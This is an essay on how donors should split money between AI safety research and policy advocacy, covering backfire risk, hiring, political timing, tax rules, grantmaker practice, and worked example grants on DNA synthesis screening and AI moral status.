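**How likely is the work to backfire, and how badly?** Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of winning a law worth 100 units, for an expected gain of 5. A 10% chance of losing 20 units through a damaged reputation would reduce the expected gain to 3. If the damage were 60 units, the campaign would do more harm than good on average. People who warn about backfire seldom estimate the chance or the size of the damage.

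Dickens isn't very worried that advocacy will backfire. He reviewed studies of protests and concluded that peaceful ones increase public support. He infers that milder kinds of advocacy probably don't backfire, though he says he has no direct evidence, and it troubles him that some people he respects disagree. He also briefly reviewed past regulation, and his impression was that weak rules led to stronger ones more often than not. Green-Lowe thinks that roughly four hours of training per person can prevent most partisan blunders, such as comparing AI to global warming in front of a Republican.

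Neither makes a strong case about the worst outcomes, because training an advocate not to give offence doesn't improve a bad law. Research can backfire too. Dickens thinks talk about AI's importance has encouraged people to build it, and a research paper can do that just as a speech can.

**Are there good people to hire?** Green-Lowe uses the building-site analogy again to argue for retraining researchers as advocates. A surveyor who spends six months learning carpentry may still get more houses built that year than if she had stayed on as the site's sixth surveyor. Whether retraining researchers is worthwhile depends on a. At the 2025 split, the next advocate is worth 1.2 times as much as the next researcher if a is 0.25, and 3.6 times as much if a is 0.5. Even if training took no time or money, a former researcher would have to be at least 83% as good as an existing advocate to justify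 the change in the first case, and at least 28% as good in the second.

Training makes the difference larger. If a researcher produces nothing for six months and then becomes as good as the other advocates, the change makes up for the lost work after about eight months if a is 0.5, but takes nearly three years if a is 0.25. It may never do so for someone who hates meeting strangers.

Funders can also hire people who are already good at lobbying. Dickens points out that some professional lobbyists will work for any cause, and advises groups to look for former policymakers and their staff. Green-Lowe says that people with families and mortgages want more security than a six- or twelve-month grant provides. A funder could therefore test whether talent is scarce by offering three years of salary and counting the qualified applicants.

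**Is there a political opening?** Green-Lowe thinks whether a bill passes depends more on the news and the strength of the campaign than on the exact quality of the policy. In the summer of 2001, the US Congress was seriously considering a patients' bill of rights, and President Bush was negotiating a guest worker programme with Mexico. After the attacks of 11 September, politicians turned their attention away from both projects, and the donors who had supported them did not get the result they wanted, though their decision had been reasonable.

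Some signs of an opening are easy to check, such as a hearing date, a sponsor on the right committee or the deadline for a public consultation. The new Congress in January 2027 will have several AI bills to consider, so someone who can negotiate amendments is more useful now than in a year when no bills are advancing. In quieter periods, it makes more sense to draft bills and get to know officials.

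Segerie considers an objection that favors research. Some people expect political will to rise by itself as AI improves, and think the main thing missing will then be a reliable way to verify that countries are keeping an agreement. If so, researchers should be working on verification now. Segerie answers that political will won't rise fast enough, and that the basic verification methods are already good enough to start with. The second claim is technical, so a funder could check it with engineers who have no stake in his argument.

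**Whose money is it?** A private foundation can't pay for lobbying, however effective the lobbying would be. A wealthy individual can, but loses the tax deduction. For the donor in the earlier example, a 501(c)(4) has to achieve about 52% more with each dollar than a 501(c)(3) to be the better choice. Smaller donors may lose nothing. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 to charity in a year gets no federal deduction anyway, because the 2026 rules only allow a deduction for giving above 0.5% of income.

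So even donors who agree about the ideal split should fund different things. Individuals should pay for more of the lobbying, and foundations for more of the research and public education. Small donors are especially useful to political action committees (PACs), because the law caps what each person may give. A staff member at Americans for Responsible Innovation told Dickens that the best opportunities depended on small donors for this reason. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises political donors, has estimated that gifts to politicians and PACs do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. The estimate is informal, and the mixed results of the 2026 elections don't support such a precise figure.

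### Research that serves advocates

A funder doesn't always have to choose between research and advocacy, because some research mainly helps advocates. This includes drafting, polling and legal surveys, which are on level 2 of Green-Lowe's ladder. In the invented example, they would make each advocate 3% more effective instead of 1%.

Drafting legislation looks like a particularly good use of money. Dickens found that few people in AI safety were doing it, although legislators commonly sponsor bills that outsiders have written. Someone who had drafted AI bills told him they wished more people were doing it. A small team could produce a lot of bills by drawing on existing research, and could hire specialist lawyers who know nothing about AI to write the final text. An analyst can move into this work far more easily than into lobbying.

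The main danger is that nobody will use the drafts. A funder could reduce this risk by first asking an advocate or a legislative office which bill they need. Polling needs a similar check, because a survey of which arguments people like may be a poor guide to what persuades a minister's adviser.

Segerie also wants engineers to build a shared library of safety tools that any AI company could install. Each company now develops its own, and the safety teams at smaller companies may have only a handful of people. The library would help advocates because companies would find it harder to call a rule impractical if they could get the tools it requires for free.

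Campaign groups are probably least likely to pay for research that might prove their own strategy wrong, so an independent funder should pay for it. A small study showing that a planned law would do harm could save the whole cost of campaigning for it and prevent that harm.

### How funders say they decide

Funders don't claim to calculate marginal returns precisely, and several say they lack the time to try. Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, possibly more than $100 million, and that this money will usually go unspent if it hires one person fewer. Thezvi, a blogger who recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely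 heavily on rules of thumb.

This shortage may favour research over advocacy. A grantmaker who can examine only 20 applications will move more money by choosing large, established organisations, and most of those do research. A lobbying group that needs $200,000 may take as long to check as a laboratory that needs $20 million, so it could be neglected even if everyone agreed that its work was valuable.

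Coefficient Giving also says it can typically offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as what Good Ventures, its main source of money, would fund next. One reason is that Good Ventures isn't well placed to support some kinds of work. Coefficient Giving wants to attract outside donors, so it has an interest in making these grants sound good. But its claim fits the idea that it matters who gives the money, and that some of the best grants are ones the largest donor can't or won't make.

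In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal argues for spending the money on capacity-building instead, which means recruiting and training people for the field. She does this work at Coefficient Giving, where her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She reasons that a person almost doubles their lifetime impact by persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety. She thinks many of the people research organisations are now hiring would achieve more by founding a training organisation or joining one early.

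Her best evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Her team asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first, with 25%.

The survey shows that the programmes mattered to people who ended up in the field, but it can't show how many other participants did something else, or how many of the 329 would have entered the field without help. Bergal acknowledges that she has no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with direct work and is relying on intuition.

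Bergal's argument resembles Green-Lowe's, since both are about multiplying other people's work, but they would spend the money differently. A surveyor makes existing carpenters more efficient, while a recruiter finds more of them, so recruiting can be worthwhile even when the core team is tiny. Its effect on the balance between research and advocacy depends on which jobs the recruits take. Most existing programmes prepare people for research, so expanding them unchanged would leave advocates even more outnumbered. A fellowship that placed people in legislative offices and lobbying firms might satisfy both Bergal and Green-Lowe.

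How soon advanced AI is expected also matters. One LessWrong commenter on Bergal's essay, who expects AI to match top human experts in 2028, would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment, since newcomers may not become useful researchers in time. Another commenter replied that research accounts for very little of the impact of people in AI safety, and that AI tools can help newcomers contribute sooner.

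Dickens has published more of his reasoning than most donors. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he divided the field into technical research and policy, and noted that policy could be split into research and advocacy. The next year, he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which no grantmaker was supporting. It was the only American group he had found that both ran letter-writing campaigns on AI bills and organised protests he approved of. He also wanted a group that openly put the risk of losing control of AI first, because he thinks a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse.

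Dickens prefers political advocacy to protest in principle. But most of the information about lobbying comes from the lobbyists, and he doesn't trust them to judge themselves honestly. Most of his charitable money was also in a donor-advised fund, which couldn't support political groups. So he directed his largest planned gift away from his favourite kind of work for reasons that had little to do with that work's marginal return. He also admits that he isn't qualified to evaluate policy organisations, and does so only because he trusts nobody else enough to do it for him.

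Green-Lowe thinks the big funders have the same weakness. They consult outsiders about political grants, but he says many of these advisers are junior, such as first-time congressional fellows, and have seen only one Congress at work. Funders can ignore good advice without anyone noticing, because no procedure requires them to record rejecting it. He wants them to employ experienced advocates as full members of staff. He gives some credit to Open Philanthropy, which hired a governance expert in April 2025, and to Longview Philanthropy, which advertised for an AI policy expert that June, but thinks both acted too late.

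One grant manager who read his draft replied that public complaints like this would make such experts harder to recruit. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the complaint is wrong. Experienced lobbyists would be better at spotting a weak campaign plan, though they might overrate lobbying as researchers may overrate research. A funder could guard against both biases by asking a researcher and an advocate to forecast what each grant will achieve. It could later publish the forecasts and give more weight to whoever was more accurate.

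### Two grants compared

Suppose a donor is considering two $1 million grants. One would pay for a campaign to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. The other would pay for work on whether AI systems could have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake, for example because they can suffer.

| Question | DNA synthesis screening | Moral status of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood? | Well enough, since the danger doesn't depend on settling how much AI helps | No |
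| Is there something to campaign for? | Yes, though screening leaves gaps | Little that experts agree on |
| When would the work pay off? | Perhaps within a year or two | Unclear |
| Is it neglected? | Less than before in the United States, probably more elsewhere | Very |
| Could it backfire? | Probably not badly | An early campaign could, but research is safer |
| Who could do it? | Biosecurity experts working with lobbyists | Philosophers and scientists, who would gain little from retraining as lobbyists |
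| Is there an opening? | Yes, where officials are writing or enforcing rules | Not much use for one yet |
| Who could pay? | Individuals for lobbying, foundations for other work | Almost any donor |

DNA screening suits advocacy because most of the research legislators would ask for already exists. But the new American rules have changed the value of further advocacy there, even though the risk and the remedy are the same. Suppose that in early 2025 a $1 million campaign could have raised the chance of an American rule by ten percentage points. Now that a rule exists, a campaign there can only improve it. If the remaining improvements are worth a fifth as much as the rule itself, raising their chance by ten points is also worth a fifth as much.

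The donor should therefore begin with a few weeks of research into what the American rules leave out and which countries have large DNA suppliers but no rules of their own. Most of the money should then go to advocacy wherever the gap is largest. If the gap is in how an American agency applies the rules, a 501(c)(3) can press for changes without using up its lobbying allowance. If tests showed that customers could easily evade screening by splitting an order between companies, the donor should pay to fix screening before campaigning to make it compulsory.

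The moral status of AI systems is better suited to research than to advocacy, and even Segerie wants more study of digital sentience. A campaign would have to ask for a particular policy, and that policy could be wrong in either direction. Legal protection for systems that feel nothing could make it harder to shut down a dangerous one, while a law declaring all AI systems mere property could permit suffering on an enormous scale if some of them can feel.

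Dickens decided not to prioritise the subject, even though he thinks it may be as important as preventing AI from escaping human control and is much more neglected. If transformative AI can help people answer such questions, he argues, they gain little by working on them now. If it can't, they have almost no hope of answering them in time. He acknowledges that working on them now could help if there is enough time to make progress but not enough to put off starting, but he thinks this unlikely. He would rather slow AI down, which would leave more time for all such problems. He is quite unsure about all this and says the decision deserved more thought than he gave it.

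Dickens's dilemma seems too strict. Researchers don't have to solve consciousness to be useful. They might find a cheap precaution that makes sense whether or not AI systems have feelings, or show that a popular test for feelings is worthless before companies rely on it. In the areas he set aside, Dickens says, some enormous questions each have only one person working on them, so a second researcher could make a big difference. Slowing AI down would help more if it worked, but he doubts it will. A $1 million donation is also a larger addition to a tiny research field than to a global campaign.

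The grant should therefore go to research, preferably projects that can produce something useful within a year or two. If one of these projects identifies a precaution that most experts would support, the next grant should pay for someone to persuade AI companies to adopt it. Dickens thinks the companies already care more about AI welfare than about animal welfare, so the advocate might not need to lobby a legislature first.
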